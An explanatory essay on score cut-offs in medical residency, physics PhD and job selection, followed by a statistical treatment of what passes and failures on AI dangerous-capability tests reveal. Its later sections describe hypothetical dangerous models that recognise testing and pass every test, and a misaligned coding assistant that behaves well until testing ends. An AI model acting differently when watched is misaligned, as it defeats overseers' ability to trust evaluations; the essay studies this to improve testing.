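Medical graduates in the United States train in hospital programmes called residencies, and the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) runs the system that pairs applicants with programmes. In a March 2020 survey, NRMP (2020) asked programme directors how they used the licensing exams, chiefly Step 1, which covers basic medical science, and Step 2 CK, which covers clinical knowledge. Of 5,143 programmes, 924 (18%) responded, and only about 650 answered the questions about the exams. Directors with strong views on exams may well have been more likely to reply.

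The average programme had 789 applications for six places. It rejected 45% of them by a standard screening procedure, read 49% in depth and invited 107 people to interview. On Step 1, 55% of programmes required a target score and 43% required only a pass.

As NRMP's *At-A-Glance Program Director Survey* explains, programmes with a target could name two scores, one below which they generally did not grant interviews and one above which they almost always did. For Step 1, 337 programmes named the lower score and 281 the upper one. Since 55% of 650 is about 358, nearly all the programmes with a target had a floor and more than three quarters also had a level that more or less guaranteed an interview. With $c_1$ for the lower threshold, $c_2$ for the upper one and $x$ for the rest of the file, the rule is roughly:

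- $P(\text{interview}) \approx 0$ if $s < c_1$
- $P(\text{interview}) = h(x)$ if $c_1 \le s < c_2$
- $P(\text{interview}) \approx 1$ if $s \ge c_2$

This is not a one-sided filter, because a high enough score can make up for a weak file. It isn't fully compensatory either, because an applicant just above $c_1$ gains nothing from a few more points unless those points take them to $c_2$, and points beyond $c_2$ don't help. Applicants with the weakest files have the most to gain from the upper threshold.

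The cut-off $c_2$ must be high, because a programme that invites 107 of 789 applicants can guarantee interviews to at most one in seven, and to fewer if it wants to invite anyone else. The guarantee also covers only the interview. When directors later ranked the applicants they had interviewed, 95% considered interpersonal skills and 67% considered Step 1 scores.

All of this is based on what directors said they did. Nobody has compared the two thresholds with the same programmes' actual invitations, and "almost always" allows for some exceptions.

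### After Step 1 became pass/fail

Since January 2022, people who take Step 1 have received only a pass or a fail. The exam's sponsors hoped to ease the pressure on students and make selection depend less on a number. The change is a natural experiment in cut-offs because it kept a pass mark but removed the credit for high scores on that exam. Step 2 CK still had a numerical score, so programmes could have ranked applicants by that score instead.

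Directors' answers suggest that many did. In 2020, 78% of them considered the Step 2 score when choosing whom to interview. In NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2026), 89% did, a higher share than for any other factor, while 87% considered whether the applicant had passed Step 1. Directors who considered a Step 1 pass rated its importance at 4.4 out of 5 on average, while those who considered the Step 2 score rated it at 4.0. Directors can rate a requirement as very important even when it can't help them choose between two applicants who both meet it, so these ratings don't show which exam they use to rank applicants.

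There is less evidence that the old thresholds moved to Step 2. In 2026, 76% of programmes required graduates of American MD schools to have taken Step 2, and 26% of those required a target score, or about one programme in five overall. In 2020 the figure for Step 2 was 36%. NRMP warns against close comparison because it reworded the questions. The new version let directors say they preferred a certain score without requiring it, which may explain some of the apparent fall. The response rate in 2026 was also only 12.7%.

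*Tipping the Scales* (Bird, Godbe and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 330 people who applied to the University of Kansas for plastic surgery training in 2023–24. Of these, 137 had a numerical Step 1 score because they took the exam before it became pass/fail, and the other 193 had only a pass or fail. The two groups competed for the same places. Among applicants with a numerical score, high scores on both Step 1 and Step 2 were associated with finding a place somewhere in the country. Among the others, Step 2 scores did not predict finding a place, but strong recommendation letters, membership of a medical honour society and a degree from a top-40 medical school did. Each was associated with roughly triple the odds, or slightly more.

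If ranking had moved to the other exam, Step 2 should have mattered more for applicants without a numerical Step 1 score. But the groups were small and differed in other ways. Of those with a numerical Step 1 score, 67% had taken a year out for research, compared with 18% of the others, and 22% were reapplying after an earlier failure, compared with 6%. The estimate for Step 2 scores above 265 in the numerical group has a confidence interval from 6.6 to 999, so it indicates the direction of the effect but very little about its size. Finding an effect in one group but not in the other doesn't establish that the effects differ.

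An earlier study by the same team is more informative about cut-offs. Its evaluators more often placed applicants with a numerical Step 1 score in the top or bottom tier, and those with only a reported pass in the middle. A numerical score could help or hurt an applicant, and without one the evaluators had less reason to rank anyone high or low.

*Analyzing Predictors of Interviews Across Surgical and Nonsurgical Specialties* (Ali, Salib and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of self-reported records, covering 10,527 successful applicants from 2018 to 2024. Higher Step 2 scores went with more interviews in every specialty, but in most of them honours in clinical placements were the stronger predictor. Average Step 2 scores barely changed between 2023 and 2024, the first year in which most applicants had no numerical Step 1 score, while placement honours rose in four of the eight specialties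 compared. The analysis excludes everyone who failed to find a place, so it can't show who lost out. Applicants in ear, nose and throat surgery also cut their applications that year, from 80 to 50 on average, and there were similar falls in several other surgical fields.

A high Step 2 score clearly helps applicants, and directors say they consider Step 2 more than they used to, but the applicants' records don't show that it replaced Step 1. Directors seem to have begun relying more on letters, honours and the medical school's reputation to rank applicants. As Bird and colleagues point out, this makes it harder for someone from a lesser-known school to stand out. Less advantaged applicants to Dartmouth were hurt in the same way when they withheld a good score.

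### Where high scores earn credit

These selection systems differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove why selectors reward high scores, but it does suggest a possible cause. At Dartmouth, high scores mainly helped applicants whose scores were surprising given where they came from. A uniform minimum makes it harder to judge scores in context, because it excludes an applicant with a 690 from an obscure college before anyone has considered what that score means there. Physics departments could still have judged high scores in context, but Young and Caballero found no sign that high scores helped applicants from small universities.

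An upper threshold like the residencies' guarantees credit for high scores by definition. Like a minimum, it also spares selectors some reading, though this has a drawback that the next section discusses. But it only works with an exam that few people ace. A department that invited everyone with a perfect physics GRE score would have invited many international applicants.

How much any one score counts also depends on what other information the selectors have. *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) used 13,092 real applications to a public policy master's programme to simulate admitting the fifth of applicants with the best predicted grades. When the model used only past grades and the quality of the applicant's university, adding general GRE scores changed 13% of decisions and raised the admitted class's average by 0.05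 grade points. When it also used details from transcripts, letters and essays, adding the scores changed under 10% of decisions and raised the average by 0.03 points. An applicant admitted because of a high score still benefits greatly, even if the class average barely rises.

Physics committees also had grades, general GRE scores, letters and research records, so they may have learned little new from the physics GRE. But that would weaken the effect of low scores as well as high ones, so it could not by itself lead committees to penalize low scores without rewarding high ones.

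## Why do selectors set minimum scores, and what is lost?

Committees that reject low scores and ignore high ones often do so because they are short of time. In physics, professors choose their own department's PhD students, and Young and Caballero describe the physics GRE as a quick way to cut a large pile of applications down to one they can review. The American Astronomical Society's admissions task force, AAS (2025), found that applications to astronomy PhD programmes rose by an average of 62% between 2018–19 and 2023–24, while the average programme still made about 24 offers a year.

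A growing pile doesn't oblige anyone to use a test, though. Four fifths of the programmes in the AAS survey stopped using the physics GRE between 2018 and 2023, so they must be thinning the pile in some other way. (Dropping the exam may also have brought in some of the extra applications.)

Committees also worry about admitting someone who won't finish. Only about 60% of Americans who start a physics PhD complete it, according to *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups* (Miller, Zwickl and colleagues, 2019). Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities, mentions professors' anecdotes about "that one time we took a risk" on a low scorer. These stories all favour caution, because professors remember the student with a 620 who dropped out but rarely find out what became of the people they rejected.

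A third reason is the belief that students need a certain amount of physics to survive the first-year courses, but that beyond this, persistence and laboratory skill matter more. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, by the physicist Alexander Small (2017), gives a version of this argument borrowed from economics. Replacing a "smart but lazy" researcher with one who is even smarter but just as lazy will do little for a laboratory's output. But Small's argument is only that extra ability has diminishing returns, and ignoring differences among high scores would be justified only if it had no returns at all. Lack of time explains why a committee rejects some applicants without reading their applications, but the committee could still use the scores to rank the rest.

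### When a minimum is the right rule

A one-sided filter is the right rule if nothing else can make up for skill below some level, and more skill above that level makes no useful difference. Eyesight in drivers roughly fits this description. A driver who can't read road signs is dangerous however careful they are, and one who can read them from twice the required distance isn't noticeably safer. If extra skill does help above the minimum, selectors should set the minimum and then rank those who pass. If other strengths can also make up for a shortfall, a minimum wastes useful information about how far above or below it each candidate scored.

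American employment law sometimes requires a cut-off to mark something close to a real threshold. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, describe Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority, a 1999 appeals court ruling on cut-offs that disproportionately exclude a protected group. Under the ruling, such a cut-off must reflect the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully. An employer can't defend it merely by showing that scores correlate with performance.

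Employers often use the Angoff method to estimate the minimum score a job requires. Experts estimate the probability that a barely competent person would answer each question correctly. The employer averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages to get the pass mark. If the averages on a three-question test are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the pass mark is 2 out of 3. Cascio and Aguinis point out that a cut-off based on how other candidates scored can't show what the job requires. The physics cut-off of 700 looks like that kind of cut-off, because it is a round number at about the 55th percentile.

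The federal guidelines also allow a higher cut-off if the employer ranks applicants and those below the cut-off would have little chance of being hired anyway. The same reasoning is the best defence of a minimum score that a department sets to save reading time. It holds only if the department would have rejected nearly everyone below the minimum after reading their files.

Small shows what committees implicitly assume when they set minimums on two measures. With $x$ for the test score, $y$ for research experience, and $x_c$ and $y_c$ for the minimums, an applicant gets in if

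$$\min\left(\frac{x}{x_c}, \frac{y}{y_c}\right) \ge 1$$

A committee that sets a minimum on each measure treats applicants as only as good as their weakest attribute. In Small's simulations, strengths compensate for weaknesses. Test and research scores, $x$ and $y$, each have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and average performance for a given pair of scores is $\sqrt{1+xy}$. To admit 23% of applicants with equal minimums, a committee has to set both at about 3.05. It then rejects someone with a 5 on the test and 2.9 in research, whose predicted performance is 3.9, and admits someone with 3.1 on both, whose predicted performance is 3.3. Small chose the formula for illustration, so the example shows what is lost if strengths do compensate for weaknesses, but not whether they do.

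Even a real threshold would be hard to apply with this exam. Miller and colleagues give its standard error of measurement as 49 points, so a student whose true level is 740 will score below 700 about one time in five.

### How many departments use one

Under the heading "Don't use cut scores," ETS's *Best Practices for Admissions with GRE Scores* warns departments that they might lose an applicant who would be a great asset. Elsewhere ETS writes that departments should never deny admission based on GRE scores alone.

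Mikkelsen and colleagues report that 32% of physics programmes in a national survey said they filtered applicants by a minimum physics GRE score (Potvin, Chari and Hodapp, 2017, *Investigating approaches to diversity in a national survey*). The true share was probably higher, because several programmes that denied having a minimum mentioned a "rough cut-off" or a "preferable score". Training material from the American Physical Society (APS) quotes a professor whose department had "no fixed cutoff", except that the quantitative score on the general GRE should be at about the 90th percentile or higher.

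### Who falls below 700

Miller and colleagues compared the Americans who took the physics GRE between 2009 and 2015 with those who scored above 700:

| Group | Share of American test-takers | Share of those above 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 11% |
| Black | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Hispanic | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| White | 78% | 78% |
| Asian | 7.8% | 11.4% |

On these figures, a woman was about half as likely as a man to score above 700.

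An applicant's chance of clearing a cut-off also varies with their college. Mikkelsen and colleagues modelled which applicants to the five Midwestern departments would clear cut-offs from 620 to 800. At the same grades, gender and race, applicants from universities with the highest levels of research had 1.6 to 2.0 times the odds of clearing the cut-off. At a cut-off of 770, applicants from private universities had roughly twice the odds of those from public ones. For comparison, an increase in average grade from about a B to a B+ multiplied the odds by at least 2.5.

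A large undergraduate physics programme also seemed to help, but this result is less certain. It was statistically significant at every cut-off when Mikkelsen and colleagues measured programme size by the larger of a department's two most recent graduating classes, but at only 37% of cut-offs when they used the smaller. Most of the college effects also weakened when they removed applications that might be duplicates.

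One likely cause is that many American students take the exam before they have finished the advanced courses it covers, and small colleges may not offer those courses every year. Such colleges award roughly 40% of the country's physics degrees, according to *Response to comment on “Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria”* (Miller, Zwickl and colleagues, 2020). A low score may then accurately measure the physics a student has covered so far but poorly predict what they will know two years later.

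None of this proves that the exam is unfair to people from small colleges. Gehringer (2024) argues in *The GRE in Admissions* that proving it would require showing that students from selective colleges do worse than expected in graduate school, and found no research on the question.

### Prize fellows with low scores

Some people who score below the usual minimums become very successful scientists. *Physics GRE Scores of Prize Postdoctoral Fellows in Astronomy* (Levesque, Bezanson and Tremblay, 2015) describes a survey sent to 271 astronomers who had held prestigious American fellowships, such as the Hubble and the Einstein, since 2010. Of these, 149 reported a physics GRE score. A minimum at the 60th percentile would have excluded 44% of those 149, including 60% of the women and a third of the men. Even a minimum at the 20th percentile would have excluded ten people.

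Levesque and colleagues reported finding no evidence that the exam predicts success. But they surveyed only fellowship winners, and comparing them with all test-takers suggests otherwise. About 60% of test-takers score below the 60th percentile, so if scores had nothing to do with fellowships, about 60% of the fellows should have scored below it too. Only 44% did, which means that someone above the line was about twice as likely to become a fellow as someone below it. Admissions committees may have caused part of this advantage by giving high scorers the places that lead to fellowships. The percentiles also cover everyone who took the exam, most of whom never meant to be astronomers. Still, the survey only weakly supports the view that scores don't matter.

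Small counters that successful low scorers are to be expected if success depends on several things and the exam measures only one of them. Since other people would have won the fellowships, astronomy would have lost only the difference between the 65 astronomers excluded by a minimum score and their replacements, which nobody has measured. But the 65 are good evidence against the belief that the 60th percentile marks a level of physics every astronomer needs.

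### Does the exam predict who finishes?

Miller and colleagues tried to test directly the fear that students with low scores will drop out. They collected records on 3,962 students who started physics PhDs in 24 programmes between 2000 and 2010, and modelled completion using undergraduate grades, three GRE scores, demographic details and programme rank. Grades predicted completion in all four versions of the model, the quantitative GRE in two, and the physics GRE in none. Among Americans, students at the 90th percentile on the physics GRE were about 7 percentage points more likely to finish than those at the 10th, but the difference was not statistically significant.

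Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, criticized almost every step of the analysis. One objection is that people who do well on the quantitative GRE tend to do well on the physics GRE, so a model that includes both scores splits their joint effect and makes the effect of each look uncertain. Weissman compares this to predicting people's height from the sizes of their left and right shoes. Neither size would look significant with the other in the model, but discarding both would be a mistake.

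Weissman combined the two scores using the study's published figures, and the effect was 4.5 standard errors from zero. Among Americans, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the combined score multiplied the odds of finishing by about 2.1, slightly more than the same move in grades did. If 70% of students finish on average, that raises the chance of finishing from roughly 62% to 77%.

Small (2020) argued in a letter to Physics Today, *The usefulness of GRE scores*, that finishing a degree is a crude measure because it puts a brilliant thesis and a barely adequate one in the same category. A large meta-analysis found that GRE scores did predict finer measures, such as research productivity and professors' ratings.

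### Range restriction

The other main objection is that Miller and colleagues could only study students whom departments had admitted. When selectors admit only high scorers, and researchers can observe only those admitted, the correlation between scores and later performance gets weaker. Statisticians call this range restriction. Here are eight invented applicants, with the performance each would show as a student, ranked from 1 (worst) to 8 (best):

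| Score | 500 | 550 | 600 | 650 | 700 | 750 | 800 | 850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

Across all eight applicants, the correlation between score and performance is 0.86. If the department admits only those who score at least 700, it sees only how the last four perform, and among them the correlation is 0.2. A professor there could sincerely report that scores hardly matter, even though everyone admitted would do better than everyone rejected. A department with a strict minimum can't test that minimum from its own records, because they include nobody who scored below it.

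Weissman cites a study of the Swedish driving test in which the correlation between two parts of the test fell by more than half when researchers looked only at people who had passed the first part. Another study found that GRE scores predicted performance well, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.70, among psychology students whose programme had ignored the GRE in admissions.

Admissions can hide a test's value even when the admitted students have a wide range of scores. A committee that admits someone with a low score usually has a reason, such as an excellent research record. If test scores and research are unrelated among applicants, and a committee weights them equally and admits everyone with an above-average total, test scores and research will have a correlation of -0.47 among those admitted. The low scorers then do well because of their research, which makes the test look useless. In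 one of Small's simulations, a committee gives the test twice as much weight as it should, and test scores then show no significant correlation with performance among those admitted. So a weak correlation may mean that a committee relies too heavily on a useful test.

This is why Weissman and Small both object to including programme rank in the model. Including it means comparing students within the same tier of programme, who have already passed through similar selection. That brings back the problem that a wide sample of programmes should have reduced.

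In their response, Miller and colleagues dropped the tiers and allowed for differences between individual programmes instead. The effect of the physics GRE hardly changed and just missed significance (p = 0.06). Weissman replied that comparing students within single programmes restricts the range even more. Miller and colleagues also published the spread of scores. The middle half of their students spanned 43 percentile points on the physics GRE, against 49 for all physicists who took the exam, so the range was only slightly restricted. It was restricted a lot on the quantitative GRE, where the figures were 10 and 22.

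The response contains some evidence for Weissman's side. Miller and colleagues compared models on a standard measure of fit, on which differences of up to 2 count as ties. In the full sample, the model with grades alone was 7.6 points worse than the one that also included GRE scores. So the scores seem to carry some information about who will finish, though not much.

That is still a poor argument for a minimum score. On Weissman's figures, well over half of the students at the 10th percentile finish, so a department that rejects everyone like them turns away more future PhDs than dropouts. And if the odds of finishing keep rising with the score, as Weissman's calculation assumes, a department should prefer a 900 to a 720. Weissman proposed a randomised trial in which departments would use GRE scores in one year and ignore them in another. Miller and colleagues thought it would be better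 to work on known causes of dropping out, such as unwelcoming departments and conflicts with supervisors.

### The price of a low cut-off

Employers face the same choice, and Hunter and Hunter (1984), in *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*, put a price on it. For entry-level jobs in the US federal government, they estimated that using a low cut-off, instead of hiring the highest scorers first, would lose 83% of the value of hiring by ability. The usual formula for that value is

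$$\text{gain} = N \times T \times r \times SD_y \times \bar{z}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people hired, $T$ is how many years they stay, and $r$ is the test's correlation with job performance, called its validity. $SD_y$ is the yearly value of a one-standard-deviation difference in performance, and $\bar{z}$ is how far the average recruit's test score exceeds the average applicant's, in standard deviations.

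The choice of rule changes only $\bar{z}$. Suppose that an employer hires one applicant in ten, that scores follow a bell curve, and that the employer picks at random among those who pass:

| Applicants rejected by the cut-off | Average score of recruits ($\bar{z}$) | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 16% | 0.29 | 84% |
| Lowest 50% | 0.80 | 55% |
| Lowest 80% | 1.40 | 20% |
| Lowest 90% (same as hiring from the top) | 1.75 | 0% |

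A cut-off that rejects about the lowest sixth produces a loss close to Hunter and Hunter's figure. Most of the benefit of a good test comes from using scores to choose among the people who pass, so an employer who ignores score differences above the cut-off loses most of that benefit.

The calculation assumes that selectors choose at random among the applicants who pass. This is its least realistic assumption for a physics department, which uses grades and letters to choose among them. Since grades and letters partly reflect the same abilities as the exam, the department would lose less than the calculation suggests. The calculation also assumes that the best scorers are as likely as everyone else to accept an offer.

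Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that the usual upward adjustments to validity for range restriction had been too large. They cut the estimated validity of general cognitive ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31. On their estimate, hiring by ability is worth about two fifths less than employers had thought, because the gain is proportional to $r$. The 83% does not change, because $r$ affects the gain under both rules equally.

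The percentage depends on performance rising in a straight line with ability. If ability stopped mattering just above the cut-off, an employer would lose nothing by ignoring differences among the higher scores.

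## How much does a pass tell you compared with a failure?

How much one can learn from a test of whether an AI model is dangerous depends on the test's sensitivity (the probability that a dangerous model fails) and its false alarm rate (the probability that a harmless model fails). With these and a starting estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous, one can calculate how far a pass or a failure should move that estimate. A failure usually moves it further than a pass on a demanding test, but a pass can move it further on an easy one.

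### Two error rates and a starting estimate

In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, so a model picked at random has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The test is hard, perhaps a simulated attack on a company's whole network, and has a sensitivity of 60% and a false alarm rate of 2%. This means 120 dangerous models and 16 harmless ones fail, while 80 dangerous models and 784 harmless ones pass. Of the 136 models that fail, 88% are dangerous, compared with 9% of the 864 that pass. A failure therefore makes it very likely that a model is dangerous, while a pass only about halves the initial 20% chance.

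Bayes' rule gives the same answer from odds. The odds of danger after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the model is dangerous than if it is not. With $q_1$ for the sensitivity and $q_0$ for the false alarm rate:

$$LR_{\text{failure}} = \frac{q_1}{q_0} \qquad LR_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

A 20% chance means odds of 0.25. A failure multiplies those odds by 0.60/0.02 = 30, giving odds of 7.5, or an 88% chance. A pass multiplies the original odds by 0.40/0.98 = 0.41, giving odds of 0.10, or a 9% chance.

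Doctors use the same two ratios for diagnostic tests. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) points out that if the first ratio is above 1, the second must be below 1. So if a failure is evidence of danger, a pass must be some evidence of safety, though it may be very weak.

A pass changes the odds by a larger factor than a failure exactly when $q_0(1-q_0)$ is greater than $q_1(1-q_1)$, that is, when the false alarm rate is closer to 50% than the sensitivity is. In the example, the sensitivity is 10 points away from 50% and the false alarm rate is 48 points away, so a failure changes the odds by much more than a pass does.

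Reducing false alarms barely makes a pass more informative. If the developer eliminated them, every model that failed would be dangerous, but a model that passed would still have a 9% chance of being dangerous. If the developer instead raised the sensitivity to 95% and left false alarms at 2%, only 10 of the 794 passing models, or 1.3%, would be dangerous.

Whether a 1.3% chance of danger is low enough depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the standard decision rule, under which a developer releases a model only if the odds of danger are no higher than the harm from a needless delay divided by the harm from a dangerous release. If a dangerous release is 100 times as harmful, the odds can be at most 1 to 100, a chance of just under 1%. A pass on the better test lowers the chance from 20% to 1.3%, which is still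 slightly too high.

Nobody knows these error rates precisely. Kaur recommends measuring sensitivity on a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous capability, and observes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often the test detects them. One control is too few for a precise figure. To be 95% confident that a test detects at least 95% of dangerous models, a developer would need to test 59 such models and have all of them fail, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%. Developers are unlikely to have 59, and variants of a single model would hardly count as separate examples.

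Sensitivity can be very low when testers try a task only once. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports tests of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The most capable agent did irreversible damage on only one of 20 tasks, and a single run of that task missed the damage 84% of the time. With a sensitivity of 16% and no false alarms, a pass lowers a 20% chance of danger only to 17%. Eighteen independent runs would reveal the damage about 96% of the time, if the testers ran the right task.

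### Tests that rule a danger out

Suppose the developer instead tests for a skill that a dangerous model would need but that many harmless models also have, such as finding the mistake in a standard laboratory procedure. The sensitivity is 95% and the false alarm rate is 40%. In this case, 190 dangerous and 320 harmless models fail, so a failure raises the chance of danger only to 37%. Of the 490 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance to 2%.

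| Test | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Share of models that pass | Chance of danger after a failure | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 60% | 2% | 86% | 88% | 9% |
| Hard, with better detection | 95% | 2% | 79% | 92% | 1.3% |
| Easy | 95% | 40% | 49% | 37% | 2% |
| Easy, after most models have improved | 99% | 95% | 4% | 21% | 5% |

The easy test's two results move the estimated probability of danger by similar amounts, up 17 percentage points after a failure and down 18 after a pass. But a failure multiplies the odds of danger by only 2.4, while a pass divides them by 12. The odds matter more to a developer who needs to get the probability of danger below some small figure.

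*dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this kind of test in biology. Models of the time did as well as PhD students on difficult questions about the science behind biological weapons, but far worse than PhD-level researchers at working out why a lab procedure had failed. The poor troubleshooting was reassuring, because a model that can't help an expert with a failed experiment probably can't guide a novice through making a whole weapon. The good scores on the science questions were not very alarming, because knowing the facts is only a small part of the work.

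One reader objected that practical laboratory skill is a weak defence, because a great many people have it and could teach it. This is an objection to the 95% figure, because if an attacker can get the skill from another person, a model can be dangerous without it, and more of the dangerous models will pass.

The essay objects that developers replace each easy test with a harder one as models begin to succeed at it, and may end up with no result that would convince anyone of the danger. The last row of the table shows why developers have to replace the easy tests. Once 95% of harmless models have the skill, a failure leaves the estimate almost unchanged at 21%. A pass is still decent evidence of safety, but only 4% of models pass.

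Anthropic calls such tests "rule-out" evaluations. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because the model's improved scores meant Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that it could help with weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored at or near the top of the scale on many of the most concrete tests.

A test that could instead show that an AI is dangerous would need few false alarms. The essay proposes giving non-experts $50,000, a basic laboratory and three months to make a relatively harmless virus, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. If many of those with the AI mentor succeeded and hardly any of the others did, the result would be hard to explain away.

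### Why more passes may not help

Running more tests may compensate for low sensitivity. If each run of the original hard test had an independent 60% chance of catching a dangerous model, five passes in a row would lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 0.3%.

But some dangerous models might pass every test for a shared reason, perhaps because they recognise when someone is testing them or because the testers left out the same important tool each time. Suppose this is true of 30% of dangerous models, and the other 70% each have a six-in-seven chance of failing any given test. A single test still has a sensitivity of 60%, so one pass is as informative as before.

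| Passes in a row | Chance of danger if tests are independent | If 30% of dangerous models always pass | The same, with 2% false alarms on each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 7.0% | 7.7% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| 100 | effectively zero | 7.0% | 36% |

If the tests raise no false alarms, a model that passes all of them still has at least a 7% chance of being dangerous, however many tests the developer runs. The later tests only catch models that the earlier ones had almost certainly caught already. The lowest possible odds of danger are the starting odds multiplied by the share of dangerous models that always pass. To lower the chance of danger from 20% to 0.1%, that share would have to be below 0.4%, and more tests of the same kind can't show that it is.

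In the last column, more passes eventually make things worse. If a harmless model has a 2% chance of a false alarm each time, it has only a 13% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, whereas the hidden 30% of dangerous models always manage it. A perfect record is then suspicious. (The effect is weaker if false alarms also come from fixed features of a model, because most harmless models would then pass all 100.)

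*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same effect in police line-ups. It assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but that in a biased line-up a witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased, and the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

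The case for an AI model's safety can depend heavily on the assumption that its test results are independent. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI coding assistant that passes 1,000 tests. They assume a 50% chance beforehand that it is misaligned, meaning here that it would deliberately write insecure code, and that a misaligned assistant would do so on 1% of tasks, independently. A misaligned assistant would then pass all 1,000 tests with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so the passes reduce the chance that this one is misaligned to less than one in 20,000. The paper calls this the naïve safety case, since an assistant that reasons about its situation might behave well until the tests are over. If 30% of misaligned assistants did that, the chance of misalignment after 1,000 passes would be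 23%.

### No successes in n attempts

An evaluation usually consists of many attempts at a task, and its designers want to know how often the model succeeds. They can put a limit on the success rate even if the model never succeeds. If it has a probability $p$ of succeeding on each attempt, the probability of no successes in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

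$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 attempts without a success, the upper limit on the model's success rate is about 3%. A model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of failing all 100. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

The approximation works for more than about 30 attempts. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to also ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the harm. In an AI evaluation, if the graders overlook half of the successes, the upper limit on the success rate after 100 attempts with no recorded successes is 6%, not 3%.

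A 3% upper limit on the success rate is not very reassuring when people can keep trying. A user with a 3% chance per attempt has an even chance of succeeding within 23 attempts. At one in a thousand, that takes about 700 attempts. In the proposed virus experiment, where each attempt would take a person three months, the upper limit would still be about 6% if 50 people with AI mentors all failed. An experiment of that size couldn't rule out a 5% success rate, which the essay discusses as a possible reason for drastic action.

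The limit is also not an estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% limits in later decisions out of caution can backfire. Suppose a developer has tried one model 100 times and another 3,000 times, with no successes from either. Treating the limits as estimates would make the first model look 30 times as risky, when the developer knows only that it has been tested less. The paper recommends combining the results with whatever is already known about the likely rate.

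Kaur shows how the value of a clean run depends on how rare the harm is. One example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all 520, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. Kaur then compares two possible models, one of which gives harmful answers twice as often as the other. The table treats the model with the higher rate as dangerous and the other as acceptable, counts any harmful answer as a failure, and starts from the usual 20%.

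| Harmful answers: dangerous and acceptable model | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Chance of danger after a failure | Chance of danger after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 99.5% | 93% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 41% | 23% | 31% | 16% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 5% | 2.6% | 33% | 19.6% |

The same 520 requests work like the easy test when harmful answers are common and like a poor version of the hard test when they are rare. At a rate of 1%, either model will probably give at least one harmful answer, so a clean run is surprising and informative. At 0.01%, you would expect a clean run from both.

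(Kaur compares a clean run with exactly one harmful answer and also finds that the clean run is stronger evidence when harm is common. But at 1%, a single harmful answer in 520 is itself reassuring, because the dangerous model would average about five. For a gate that a model either passes or fails, the right comparison is with one or more.)

Developers can't always solve this by adding requests. Benchmark writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one tends to refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of requests by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of versions and $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's responses to them. With 25 versions of each request and a correlation of 0.1, 520 requests provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from under 0.6% to roughly 2%.

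Testing more skilfully helps more than lengthening a list of fixed requests. In one of Kaur's invented examples, expert testers who act as attackers break through the defences of 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. When they fail to break a model, the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Achieving the same reduction with fixed requests would take about 4,400 requests if the dangerous model gave harmful answers one time in a thousand. However, if the experts broke 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, even five separate failures to break a model would be weaker evidence than one failure in the original example. An expert might try a hundred prompts in one such campaign, but these count as a single trial because each prompt depends on the answers to the previous one.

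### Concluding that a capability is absent

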